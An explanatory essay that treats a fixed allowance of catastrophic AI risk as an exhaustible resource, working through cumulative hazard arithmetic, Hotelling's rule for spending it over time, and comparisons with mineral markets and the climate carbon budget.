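# Spending a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk over time

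## What a total allowance of catastrophic risk is, and how risks add up

A total allowance of catastrophic risk is an upper limit that a society sets in advance on the probability that a technology ever causes an irreversible catastrophe. For artificial intelligence (AI), the catastrophe could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Suppose a society accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome. Every risky step, such as training a much stronger model or keeping a poorly understood one in service, uses up part of the 10 per cent. Any risk the society takes this year leaves less for later years, so it has to choose both how large the allowance should be and when to use it.

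The 10 per cent allowance is a running example chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody cited here recommends it. It is close to some well-known forecasts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. An allowance differs from these forecasts because it is a decision about how much risk to permit. Anyone who accepts both Hubinger's forecast and a 10 per cent limit has to conclude that the present course exceeds that limit.

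Economists would call the allowance an exhaustible resource, meaning a stock that shrinks with use and is never refilled. The usual example is a mine. A tonne of ore sold today cannot be sold in ten years, so selling it costs the owner more than the digging. That extra cost, called the scarcity rent, is the value of having one more unit left to use later. A carbon budget, which caps total emissions instead of yearly ones, works the same way. A society that spends more of its risk allowance early than late is front-loading. Whether that makes sense depends on factors such as how fast the benefits of AI grow and how fast the technology becomes safer.

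The comparison with a mine is imperfect. Ore is in the ground whether or not anyone limits the digging, while the allowance exists only because people decided on it and keep to it. A mine owner can also weigh the ore removed, but a society would have to estimate how much risk it has used, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the chance of one was 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

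### Adding up hazard

The hazard rate (h) is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard (H) is the hazard rate added up over time. If we divide the period into many short intervals of length dt, the chance of getting through one without catastrophe is about 1 − h·dt. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these factors, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. The probability of catastrophe over the period is therefore 1 − e^(−H). Economists use the same approach for environmental disasters, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to AI, where a hazard rate of 0.01 a month over a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

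People more often state risks as probabilities per year, and it is tempting to add those. The true total is smaller.

| Risk taken | Plain sum | Actual probability | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 1% | 10% | 9.6% | 0.101 |
| 10 years at 5% | 50% | 40.1% | 0.513 |
| 4 years at 25% | 100% | 68.4% | 1.151 |
| 100 years at 1% | 100% | 63.4% | 1.005 |

The reason is that a society runs the second year's risk only if it survived the first. Take the four years at 25 per cent. Three quarters of the possible histories get through year one. A quarter of those fail in year two, which is 18.75 per cent of the original histories instead of 25. After four years 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 31.6 per cent, remain. The rule is to multiply the chances of survival and subtract the result from one. The years need not be independent for this to work, as long as each yearly figure is the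 chance of catastrophe given survival up to that year. (Chances of another kind do add exactly: the chances, as seen from today, that catastrophe strikes in this or that particular year. With a steady 1 per cent risk, the chance seen from today for year ten is about 0.91 per cent, because catastrophe may already have come.)

Cumulative hazard avoids this problem because it adds exactly. A yearly probability p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), and logarithms turn products into sums. A risk of 5 per cent a year is a hazard of 0.0513, so ten such years add up to 0.513, which converts back to the 40.1 per cent probability through 1 − e^(−0.513). More exactly, then, a risk allowance is a fixed upper limit on cumulative hazard, and a 10 per cent probability corresponds to H = 0.105. Hazard can be counted in points, each worth 0.01, or about one percentage point of probability when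 risks are small. The example allowance is about 10.5 points. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year uses it up in roughly ten and a half years, 5 per cent a year in just over two years, and 25 per cent a year in a little over four months.

At high probabilities the two scales give very different comparisons. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is 7.5 times a 10 per cent chance, but its cumulative hazard, which Gan gives as ln 4 or about 1.386, is 13 times the allowance. Hazard is also the natural scale for applying a safety measure's effect in one forecast to another. In the scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The same proportional cut in cumulative hazard would lower a 25 per cent forecast to 10.1 per cent.

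Simply adding the risks is good enough when their total is small. The sum always errs on the cautious side, overstating the probability by at most half the square of the sum. For risks that sum to 10 per cent, the error is at most half a percentage point. Many small risks can still have a large total, as in the example of a century at 1 per cent a year, and addition can then be inaccurate.

In 2016, a user of the forum LessWrong proposed tradeable budgets of existential risk in *Risk Contracts*. One commenter objected that people could shrink their recorded risk by redescribing it. In Russian roulette with a fresh spin before each pull, seven pulls use up 7/6 of a budget if the player adds their separate probabilities, but only about 72 per cent if the player counts them as one event. The proposer answered that the difference is negligible for small probabilities. That is true, and measuring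 risk as cumulative hazard avoids the problem even for large ones. Each pull then adds 0.182, so seven pulls total 1.276, which corresponds to a 72 per cent probability of death however the pulls are grouped.

### Why fix a total at all?

The same commenter raised a harder objection, that a budget adds nothing to weighing each risk against its benefit. Someone deciding whether to drive to the cinema can compare the fun with the small chance of dying on the road, and go if the fun is worth more. On this view, it is a mistake to be more or less cautious than that comparison suggests.

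This seems right for a society that can fully value the loss from a catastrophe, and the best total then follows from the calculation. In an invented example, the society values the loss from each point of hazard at 100 units. One group of projects uses 4 points and brings benefits of 250 units a point, a second uses 3 points and brings 150 a point, and a third uses 5 points and brings 80 a point. The society should accept the first two groups and refuse the third, which uses 7 points in total, although nobody set 7 as a target. Adding a limit of 10.5 points would change nothing. A limit of 5 points would make the society give up 2 points' worth of projects that it would otherwise want. One more point of allowance would then bring it a net gain of 50 units (150 minus 100), which is the scarcity rent. So a fixed limit matters only when it is stricter than the calculation, and anyone defending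 one has to explain why a society should turn down risks that look worth taking on its own valuation.

The proposer first replied that weighing risks against benefits is the same as reducing total existential risk for anyone who cares above all about humanity's survival. The proposer later rejected this reply and argued instead that weighing fails when many parties who cannot easily coordinate do it separately. If each of a thousand people accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain, the world faces a 63 per cent chance of destruction. But those people ignore everyone else's losses, so the example counts only against weighing one's own gains and losses, not against weighing everyone's. A stronger defence needs to show what is wrong with the full calculation, or with relying on it.

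One possible justification for a limit on total risk is people's rights. Freese (2026) points out in a short blog post, *The Threshold Problem*, that a risk has a distribution as well as a probability: some people gain if development proceeds, others bear the damage, and the person doing the calculation may have billions invested in continuing. This could be extended to claim that people who never agreed to the risk may object to exposure beyond some level, whatever others gain from it. Compensation is the usual way to settle such complaints, but Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do after an existential catastrophe. The argument from rights also supports a total limit better than a yearly one, because a person's whole exposure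 is what matters to them. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify a number. Taken strictly, it would forbid imposing any risk, so a defender of a 10 per cent limit has to explain why people can object only above that level.

Another possible reason for a ceiling is distrust of the valuation. The invented example assumed a price for catastrophe and a list of the ways it could happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes many of the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) as "not only unobserved but unanticipated", so analysts cannot even list all the events that need probabilities. If the resulting valuations tend to err in favour of going ahead, a ceiling limits the damage. Another response to the same ignorance is to try to improve the valuations. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US federal government run the same exercise for severe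 AI risks that it already requires of insurers for hypothetical terrorist attacks. *Dark Speculation* itself proposes that insurance underwriters put figures on detailed disaster scenarios.

Distrust of risk estimates also weakens the case for a fixed total. A society that sets one doesn't have to put a price on catastrophe, but it still has to estimate the hazard, which is not obviously easier. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe. In the 2016 discussion, the proposer held that a risk budget needs only upper bounds, like those rocket engineers calculate when they decide how many spare components to fit. A commenter answered with the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed low risk, and argued that people who trust such a model take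 less of the risk it covers but often more of the risk it leaves out. Upper bounds work for parts that engineers can test until they fail, but they are much less convincing for a loss of control over AI, which no one can test repeatedly.

The most practical reason for a fixed total may be political commitment. A society that judges each step separately has to win the same argument each time, against people with a great deal to gain from proceeding. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article from September 2026, says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a similar retreat in July. Companies could abandon a fixed total too, but they would have to do so openly, because every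 step counts against the same total.

Commitment also bears on the commenter's argument that the budget replenishes. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday and comes home unharmed has a whole future again on Saturday. The proposer replied that a decision uses up the budget by destroying a fraction of all possible futures, and surviving does not bring those back. Both descriptions are consistent, but the commenter measures risk from the present and the proposer measures it from the start. The choice of date matters a lot in practice, because a society that grants itself a new 10 per cent allowance every decade, on the ground that it has survived, accepts a total risk of 41 per cent over five decades. A limit on the total therefore works only if survivors keep to it even when weighing only future risks would lead them to abandon it.

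Critics can always call the size of the budget arbitrary. *Risk Contracts* suggested an initial budget of 10^(−15) for each person alive. The commenter asked where this number came from, and presumed that any sensible figure would come from a cost-benefit calculation, which the budget is meant to replace. The proposer admitted choosing it arbitrarily, but argued that some calculation is better than treating every non-zero risk of extinction as taboo. *AI risk thresholds*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives a fuller reply. It argues that reasonable but imperfect limits protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and that experts in radiology and food safety set interim limits by consensus where data are scarce. This is a good answer to disputes over whether a limit should be 9 or 11 per cent, but it doesn't settle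 whether the right order of magnitude is one in ten or one in a million. CFG also wants its limits to change as knowledge improves. That is sensible for a safety standard but awkward for a commitment, because the people under pressure to allow more risk will have a say in the revision.

### Which limits exist

*Risk Contracts* describes an unusually literal total allowance, with contracts modelled on permits to emit carbon dioxide. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough budget, and sellers would have to deduct something for the chance that the buyer breaks the terms. With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the world total comes to roughly 7 in a million, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10 per cent allowance. The post also gives a spending schedule, in which an AI that builds a successor passes on a fixed fraction of its own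 budget, and each successor does the same without end. If the fraction is one half, and each extra unit of safety work halves the risk, the first successor needs one unit, the second needs two and the tenth needs ten, for a total of 55 units over ten generations. The total work grows with the square of the number of generations, while the summed risk never exceeds the original budget.

Later work has mostly dealt with thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts. They define a threshold as a point above which further safeguards become necessary, and a risk threshold as one stated in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Such a threshold applies to one system or decision at a time and does not track accumulated risk, so a developer could stay within a 1 per cent threshold a hundred times. Participants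 generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but reached no consensus on what it should be. They also thought reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking, and expected that companies might understate their risk to stay below a threshold. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use the phrase "risk budget" for a limit on the expected harm from a single deployed system, with separate parts for data, hardware and algorithms.

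Other proposals cap the rate at which risk is taken. In a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks developers to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. At that rate the 10 per cent allowance would last ten million years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 1 per cent a month for each company as an example of a cap, and one company alone would then use up the allowance in less than a year.

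As far as public reporting up to December 2026 shows, no government or AI developer has adopted a limit on cumulative catastrophic risk. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the US federal approach as a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Anthropic's draft federal bill contains a numerical trigger, but it is based on the severity of harm rather than cumulative risk. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could block a model once at least 50 people face imminent serious harm or death, or once the model risks $1 billion of property damage. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported in late November that the United Nations was still urging countries to work towards a common framework.

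Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) checks whether companies have a plan with quantitative bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. Its reviewers found no explicit strategy at Anthropic for ensuring control or alignment. Gan (November 2026) still treats a limit on total risk as something a regulator might try. Gan argues that a monthly ceiling bounds the probability of catastrophe only loosely, while a "cumulative-hazard budget" would bound it directly.

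## Hotelling's rule for a mine, applied to a 10 per cent allowance

A society that has fixed its total risk still has to decide when to take it. Mine owners face the same decision about when to dig up their ore, and the standard answer comes from the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 paper, *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*. According to Gaudet (2007), few papers have shaped a field of economics as much. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, describes Hotelling's paper as a response to the conservation movement, which claimed that private owners would dig up minerals too fast. Hotelling argued that competing owners would choose the best pace for society if society discounts the future at the market interest rate and no other problem, such as pollution or insecure ownership, distorts the market.

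Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of ore today for 100 and pays 60 to dig it up. The remaining 40 is the net price, or scarcity rent. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, an owner who sells today and banks the 40 has 42 in a year. Leaving the tonne in the ground therefore makes sense only if the owner expects a net price of at least 42 next year. If owners expect less, they all try to sell now, which pushes today's price down. If they expect more, they hold back, which pushes it up. The market settles only when the net price rises at the interest rate, a condition known as Hotelling's rule, because owners then gain nothing by selling earlier or later. The price buyers pay rises by only 2 per cent, from 100 to 102, because digging still costs 60.

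Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find the same comparison in decisions from animal reproduction to retirement: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. Ore neither grows nor spoils in the ground, so the whole return from keeping it must come from a rising rent. Tannira and Bettencourt also point out that the rule sets only the rent's growth rate, and that its level depends on the size of the stock. A larger deposit has a lower rent today, but that rent grows at the same rate.

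### From ore to risk

Each part of the mine owner's problem has a counterpart in the risk allowance.

| Mine | Risk allowance |
|---|---|
| Ore left in the ground | Unspent hazard, 10.5 points at the start |
| Tonnes dug up per year | Hazard rate (h) |
| Price of one more tonne | Benefit of the AI progress that one more point makes possible |
| Cost of digging | Expected loss from the catastrophe that the point may cause |
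| Net price (scarcity rent) | Value of having one more point left to spend later |
| Interest rate | Discount rate (δ) |

The price of ore falls when owners sell more of it in the same year. Similarly, the extra benefit of AI progress falls as more progress is made in the same year, and the benefit curvature (η) measures how fast. Curvature makes it worth spreading the risk over many years. Without it, the society would do best to spend the whole allowance at whichever moment offered the highest discounted benefit per point of risk.

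We first assume that a unit of AI progress carries the same hazard whenever it is made, and we ignore the expected loss from catastrophe. Ignoring that loss is like assuming that ore costs nothing to dig.

Hotelling's argument relies partly on a mine owner who profits from waiting, and that part doesn't carry over. Nobody owns the right to expose everyone to a catastrophe, so no market could settle on the best pace. That leaves a planner's problem, in which a planner chooses the whole schedule on society's behalf.

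### The basic schedule

Let B(h, t) be the benefit in year t of AI progress that carries hazard h. The planner wants the largest possible sum of discounted benefits,

∫ e^(−δt) B(h(t), t) dt,

while total hazard, ∫ h(t) dt, stays within 0.105. Now suppose the planner moves a tiny amount of hazard from one year to another. The total does not change, but the benefits do. If the last bit of hazard brings a larger discounted benefit in year 20 than in year 3, moving some from year 3 to year 20 is an improvement. The best plan leaves no such improvement to make, so the discounted marginal benefit has to be the same in every year. Call this common value λ. It is today's scarcity rent, since it is what one more unit of allowance would add to the total. The marginal benefit in year t, before discounting, is then λe^(δt), so it rises at the discount rate just as the owner's net price rises at the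 interest rate.

To get an actual schedule we need a formula for the benefits. A common choice is constant curvature, which makes the marginal benefit e^(gt)·h^(−η). Here g is benefit growth, the yearly growth in what a given amount of AI progress is worth, and a 1 per cent increase in the year's hazard lowers the marginal benefit by about η per cent. The rule then requires

e^(gt)·h^(−η) = λe^(δt),

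and solving for h gives

h(t) = h(0)·e^((g − δ)t/η).

The yearly hazard therefore grows at a rate of (g − δ)/η. If δ is larger than g, this rate is negative and the society front-loads its risk. Over an endless future, the hazard then adds up to h(0)·η/(δ − g). Setting this equal to 0.105, the total hazard the allowance permits, gives a starting rate of h(0) = 0.105·(δ − g)/η.

With an illustrative discount rate of 5 per cent, no benefit growth and η = 1, the society starts spending risk at 0.53 points a year. This rate falls continuously, so the society spends 0.51 points in the first year. Half of the allowance is gone after 13.9 years. The next table shows how much the schedule depends on the inputs, again for illustrative values.

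| Discount rate (δ) | Benefit growth (g) | Curvature (η) | Starting rate, points a year | Half spent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 6.9 years |
| 5% | 0% | 1 | 0.53 | 13.9 years |
| 5% | 0% | 2 | 0.26 | 27.7 years |
| 5% | 3% | 1 | 0.21 | 34.7 years |

Doubling the curvature halves the starting rate, because a society that gains little from additional progress in the same year prefers to spread it out. Benefit growth of 3 per cent cancels most of the discounting. Economists disagree widely about the right discount rate, δ, and g is also open to dispute because it depends partly on how much people who are already rich gain from becoming richer.

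Suppose the allowance has to cover exactly 30 years instead of an endless future. With the 5 per cent discount rate, η = 1 and no growth, the yearly hazard under the best plan falls from 0.68 percentage points at the start to 0.15 at the end, compared with a constant 0.35 if the allowance were spread evenly. The best plan uses half of the allowance in a little under ten years.

A society that spread its risk evenly over the 30 years would need an allowance of about 11.5 points to do as well as the best schedule does with 10.5. The planner therefore values good timing at about one extra point of risk, or 9 per cent of the allowance. That is a modest gain for a plan that makes some years more than twice as hazardous as others. The gain comes entirely from impatience, because in this calculation early risk is no safer or more useful than late risk.

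### When waiting is always better

The formula fails if benefits grow at least as fast as the society discounts them. Suppose g and δ are both 5 per cent and η = 1. Under the rule, the hazard rate should then be constant, but any constant rate above zero eventually exceeds a finite allowance over an endless future. A rate of zero stays within the allowance, but it isn't a solution either because the first small amount of risk would bring an enormous benefit.

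No other plan is best. Any plan that stays within 10.5 points for ever must eventually take less risk in some year than it did in an earlier one. Suppose it takes 0.5 points in year 1 and 0.1 points in year 50. With η = 1, a small increase in hazard is worth five times as much in year 50 as in year 1, and when g equals δ, benefits in the two years count equally. Moving some risk from year 1 to year 50 therefore improves the plan. The new plan can be improved in the same way, since it too must take less risk in some later year than in an earlier one. If g is larger than δ, moving risk later helps even more.

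So every plan can be improved by postponing some of its risk, and a society that always did so would never spend any of its allowance. Tannira and Bettencourt describe the simple case of a single reward, where a decision-maker waits for ever because the reward always grows faster than the discount rate.

Setting a final date removes the problem, but the answer then depends largely on the date chosen. If the allowance has to last 30 years and g equals δ, the best plan is to spend an even 0.35 points a year. With g at 7 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, spending rises from 0.26 points a year at the start to 0.47 at the end. A horizon of 300 years instead of 30 would make the even rate 0.035 points, and the reasoning gives no ground for preferring either horizon. A better solution would be a reason to think that g eventually falls below δ, for instance because AI runs out of large problems to solve.

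### Using up the allowance by a fixed date

With constant curvature, the society never stops taking risks entirely, because the benefit of a little more risk grows without limit as the hazard rate approaches zero. This is mathematically convenient but hard to believe. Buyers of a mineral give it up once its price is high enough, and a society could presumably forgo further AI progress if the risk required were high enough.

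Suppose instead that the marginal benefit falls in a straight line, from some value a for the first sliver of hazard in a year to zero at 1 point a year. More than 1 point a year would be useless even if it were free. With h measured in points a year, the marginal benefit is a(1 − h), and Hotelling's rule sets it equal to a scarcity rent that rises at δ. At some date T the rent reaches a. Even the first sliver is then no longer worth its price, so risk-taking ends. Working backwards from that date gives

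h(t) = 1 − e^(−δ(T − t)),

and the total hazard up to T is T − (1 − e^(−δT))/δ points. Setting this equal to 10.5 points with a discount rate of 5 per cent gives a T of about 24.7 years. The society starts at 0.71 points a year, is down to 0.52 after ten years and 0.21 after twenty, and then stops. Without a limit it would take 1 point every year and spend the same amount in ten and a half years. The scarcity rent starts at 29 per cent of a, so even at the outset the society turns down any use of risk worth less than that.

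Stopping means that AI adds no hazard from then on, which is possible only if the society can keep its existing systems without risk.

Running out is much worse in a related model from Koopmans (1974), *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*. A planner has a finite stock of a resource that everyone needs in some minimum amount each year, so all life ends when the stock is gone. The population survives longest if it never consumes more than the minimum. Even a planner who does not discount the future chooses a constant higher level, giving up some years of survival for a better life in the rest. A planner who does discount starts higher still and lets consumption fall to that same level by the end. The higher the discount rate, the steeper the decline and the sooner the end comes.

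Koopmans' reasoning applies to the allowance if AI progress is worthless below some minimum scale, except that running out ends the benefits of new AI rather than human life. Suppose the minimum scale carries a hazard of 0.1 points a year and, above that level, the yearly benefit rises with the logarithm of the hazard. The allowance could then last at most 105 years. Under Koopmans' conditions, a planner who does not discount would take 0.27 points a year for 39 years. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the planner would start at 0.80 points a year and run out in less than 22 years, so discounting alone shortens the period in which society benefits from new AI by 17 years.

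### The chance of not surviving

So far the planner has treated later benefits as certain, although a catastrophe would end them, and has counted no loss from hazard within the allowance. Correcting each mistake changes the price of risk differently.

Let m(t) be the scarcity rent at time t if the society is still there. Suppose the society keeps one unit of allowance unspent for a short interval dt. With a chance of about h·dt, a catastrophe happens in the meantime and the unit is worth nothing. The society also discounts by δ·dt for the delay. Keeping the unit is exactly as good as spending it when

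m(t) = (1 − δ·dt)(1 − h·dt)·m(t + dt).

Multiplying out and ignoring the term in dt² shows that m grows at a rate of δ + h. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, the rent rises by 5.5 per cent a year for as long as the society survives. Tannira and Bettencourt likewise conclude that any hazard adds to the discount rate, whether it threatens the reward or whoever is waiting for it. If the rent at each date is weighted by the chance, measured from the start, of surviving to that date, it still rises at δ.

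This adjustment is small here because the 10 per cent allowance caps the sum of all years' hazard rates at 0.105. They can therefore raise the rent by a factor of at most e^(0.105), or 1.11, over the whole life of the allowance. By comparison, discounting at 5 per cent raises it by a factor of about 4.5 in 30 years.

The loss from catastrophe itself can matter far more. Let W(t) be the value of continued survival, meaning everything the society can expect to enjoy from time t on, discounted to that time. Taking slightly more risk now brings the benefits of more AI progress. It also adds to the chance of losing W, and it leaves less allowance for later. At the best level of risk these balance:

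marginal benefit = W + m.

The right-hand side is the full price of risk. W corresponds to the digging cost in the mine. If W alone keeps the society within 10.5 points, m is zero.

Including W usually flattens the schedule. In the earlier invented example, with an expected loss of 100 a point and a scarcity rent of 50, the full price is 150. If the rent rises by 5.5 per cent a year and the loss stays at 100, the full price at first rises by only 1.8 per cent a year. With η = 1 and no benefit growth, the yearly hazard then falls by 1.8 per cent a year instead of 5. The hazard falls faster later on, because the rent doubles in about 13 years and then makes up half of the full price. If W also rises over time, because the future that a catastrophe would destroy becomes more valuable, the full price rises faster and the society has more reason to take its risks early.

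A planner who leaves out W would therefore tend to spend the allowance too quickly, and might spend all of it when the benefits justify spending only part.

### Have mineral prices followed the rule?

Mineral prices have often failed to behave as Hotelling's rule suggests. Barnett and Morse (1963), whose work Livernois reviews, found no rising trend in real mineral prices between 1870 and 1957, even though extraction had accelerated. Slade (1982) examined eleven metals and fuels up to 1978 and found that many prices fell until the 1960s and then rose. This seemed to fit the rule, since savings from better technology could at first outweigh a rising rent. But Berck and Roberts (1996) added thirteen years of data and found no sound statistical evidence that prices had turned upwards. Lee, List and Strazicich (2006) allowed for sudden breaks in the same eleven series and found more downward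 than upward trends. Between 2001 and 2007, real prices rose faster than the rule can justify, by 26 per cent a year for copper and 16 per cent for crude oil.

Kronenberg (2008) concludes that the evidence clearly refutes the rule in its simplest form, which assumes perfect information and no extraction costs. Standard models based on Hotelling's theory also fail to explain how much commodity prices fluctuate. *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (Minneapolis Fed, 2014) calls this failure the "Hotelling puzzle".

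Market prices test the rule only indirectly, because the rule is about rent, which outsiders can rarely observe. Economists usually estimate the rent by subtracting an estimated extraction cost from the price. Farrow (1985) did this with monthly data from a single underground mine and ran a regression in which one coefficient should have equalled the interest rate, but it was negative. The best result in Livernois's review comes from old-growth forests in the American Pacific Northwest. The trees are centuries old, so they are practically irreplaceable, and logging companies bid at auction for the right to cut them, which reveals the rent fairly directly. Livernois, Thille and Zhang (2006) obtained a plausible interest rate of 8.6 per cent from these bids. However, timber prices fluctuate so much that the test could easily have missed a failure of the rule.

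Economists have several explanations for the poor record. Better technology lowers extraction costs and makes more of a deposit worth extracting, which reduces the rent. Costs can also rise as the best ore runs out, and Livernois notes that the rent then rises more slowly than the interest rate and may even fall. Producers with market power can hold prices above what scarcity alone would justify. The rent may also be too small to show up in prices. One study of Canadian nickel put it at no more than 5 per cent of the metal's value, at a time when known reserves were about 70 times yearly extraction. Giberson, in *Hotelling Takedown*, reports that Hart and Spiro (2011) doubt whether scarcity rents are a large part of oil and coal prices either.

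Unexpected discoveries may be the most important explanation. In 1987 the US Geological Survey put the chance that at least 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed at no more than 5 per cent. Livernois calculates that the world produced 478 billion barrels in the following two decades and still had proved reserves of more than 1,000 billion. Each such surprise raises estimates of the remaining stock and immediately lowers the rent. Owners could therefore expect the rent to rise at the interest rate every year, and the historical record would still show no such rise.

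*Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) develops this into a full model with costly exploration and random finds. It uses the model to explain why tests on past prices reject the rule while tests on expectations generally do not. That overstates how well the rule does in tests on expectations. These usually check whether a deposit sells for its current net price times its quantity, as the rule implies in the simplest model. Miller and Upton (1985) found that the values of American oil and gas companies roughly fitted this prediction, but when they updated their data, the estimated value of a barrel in the ground fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 of its net price. Livernois counts the failure of most such tests as "a cause for concern". Later studies of oil and gold attribute the failures to the simple model of production rather than to the rule, because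 a producer often cannot speed up or slow down a well or a mine at will.

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental. Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer (2020), in *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics*, went back to Hotelling's unpublished papers. According to CNRS's summary, *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool*, they concluded that the rule does badly for energy and minerals because Hotelling did not design it for them. Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, go further and argue that the rule does not follow from the simple models that supposedly yield it, so economists should treat it as a separate assumption.

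These objections seriously weaken the rule as a prediction of what mine owners do, but they weaken it much less as a condition for a good plan. A planner who knows the benefits, faces diminishing returns and has a fixed total can gain by moving risk between any two years in which its discounted marginal benefit differs. This is true even if, as one economist in Livernois's review claims, mining companies make no effort to take scarcity rent into account. The assumptions that fail for minerals can also fail for the allowance. If the planner learns that AI progress is less hazardous than expected, the scarcity rent drops and the best schedule changes, much as it does after an oil discovery. Actual spending might then differ greatly from the smooth curves above, even though the planner made no mistake.

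If a government issued 10.5 points' worth of tradeable permits and let AI companies decide when to use them, it would be relying on the companies to save permits for later years whenever the expected rise in price made this worthwhile. Mining companies have had the same incentive to hold back minerals for well over a century, and their record gives little reason to count on AI companies responding to it.

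## The carbon budget: a total limit priced by Hotelling's rule

Climate policy is the only large field where economists have applied Hotelling's rule to a limit that people chose. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to keep global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5 °C. Climate scientists convert such a target into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit before warming reaches the target. Economists can then treat the budget like ore in the ground and ask when to use it.

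A carbon budget makes sense only if warming depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. Mattauch, Millar and colleagues (2018) explain why this is roughly true in *Steering the Climate System*. A burst of CO2 warms the planet for about ten years. The temperature then stays roughly constant because land and oceans slowly absorb some of the CO2, and the cooling effect of this almost cancels the slow, continuing warming from the CO2 that remains. Each tonne also adds about the same warming however much CO2 is already in the air.

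Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put that warming at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. They estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025, and that pollutants other than CO2 will add 0.10 °C. Under a 1.5 °C limit, that leaves 0.16 °C for CO2, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and effects such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion. The published figure, presumably calculated from less rounded inputs, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

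For an 83 per cent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives only 30 billion tonnes, less than a year's emissions. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, from November, gives the newest estimate for 1.5 °C, which is 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. All these figures assume large cuts in methane and other pollutants. According to Forster and colleagues, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how well those cuts go, which is more than the total remaining.

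### From a budget to a price

A tonne of CO2 uses up the same share of the budget whether people emit it this year or in 30 years, so Hotelling's rule applies, with the carbon price as the scarcity rent. On the cheapest plan, the cost of avoiding one more tonne rises at the interest rate, and so does the carbon price that would lead firms to follow the plan. If that cost is $40 today and the interest rate is 4 per cent, it reaches about $130 in 30 years ($40 × 1.04^30). A society that expects to pay more than $130 to avoid one more tonne by then should cut emissions more now and less later.

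The cost of eliminating the last emissions sets the final price, and the size of the budget determines how soon the price has to reach it. Suppose emissions would stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year without a carbon price, a price of $130 would end them, and lower prices would cut them in proportion. Suppose also that the price rises by 4 per cent a year. With a budget of about 535 billion tonnes, the price starts at $40, which cuts emissions by 31 per cent at once, and reaches $130 after 30 years. With a budget of 150 billion tonnes, the price has to start at $73, and emissions fall by more than half at once and end within 15 years. About nine years of emissions without a carbon price would reduce the larger budget to the smaller one.

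Emissions are highest at the start of both plans, so the cheapest way to stay within the budget is to use more of it early. The basic schedule for the risk allowance also used more of the allowance early.

### Disputes over the path

The simple rule ignores the damage that emissions do while total emissions are still within the budget. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) includes this damage, so its carbon price has two parts. The first is the value of all future damage from a tonne emitted today, which grows with the world economy, at 2 per cent a year in the paper's example. The second is the scarcity rent, which grows at the real interest rate of 4.4 per cent. They correspond to the expected loss from catastrophe (W) and the scarcity rent (m) in the full price of risk.

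| What the carbon price covers | Starting price per tonne | Yearly growth | Fossil fuels end after | Total emissions, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | $12 | 2% | 78 years | 2,328 |
| Scarcity | $16 | 4.4% | 47 years | 994 |
| Damage and scarcity | $22 | 2% to 4.4% | 49 years | 994 |
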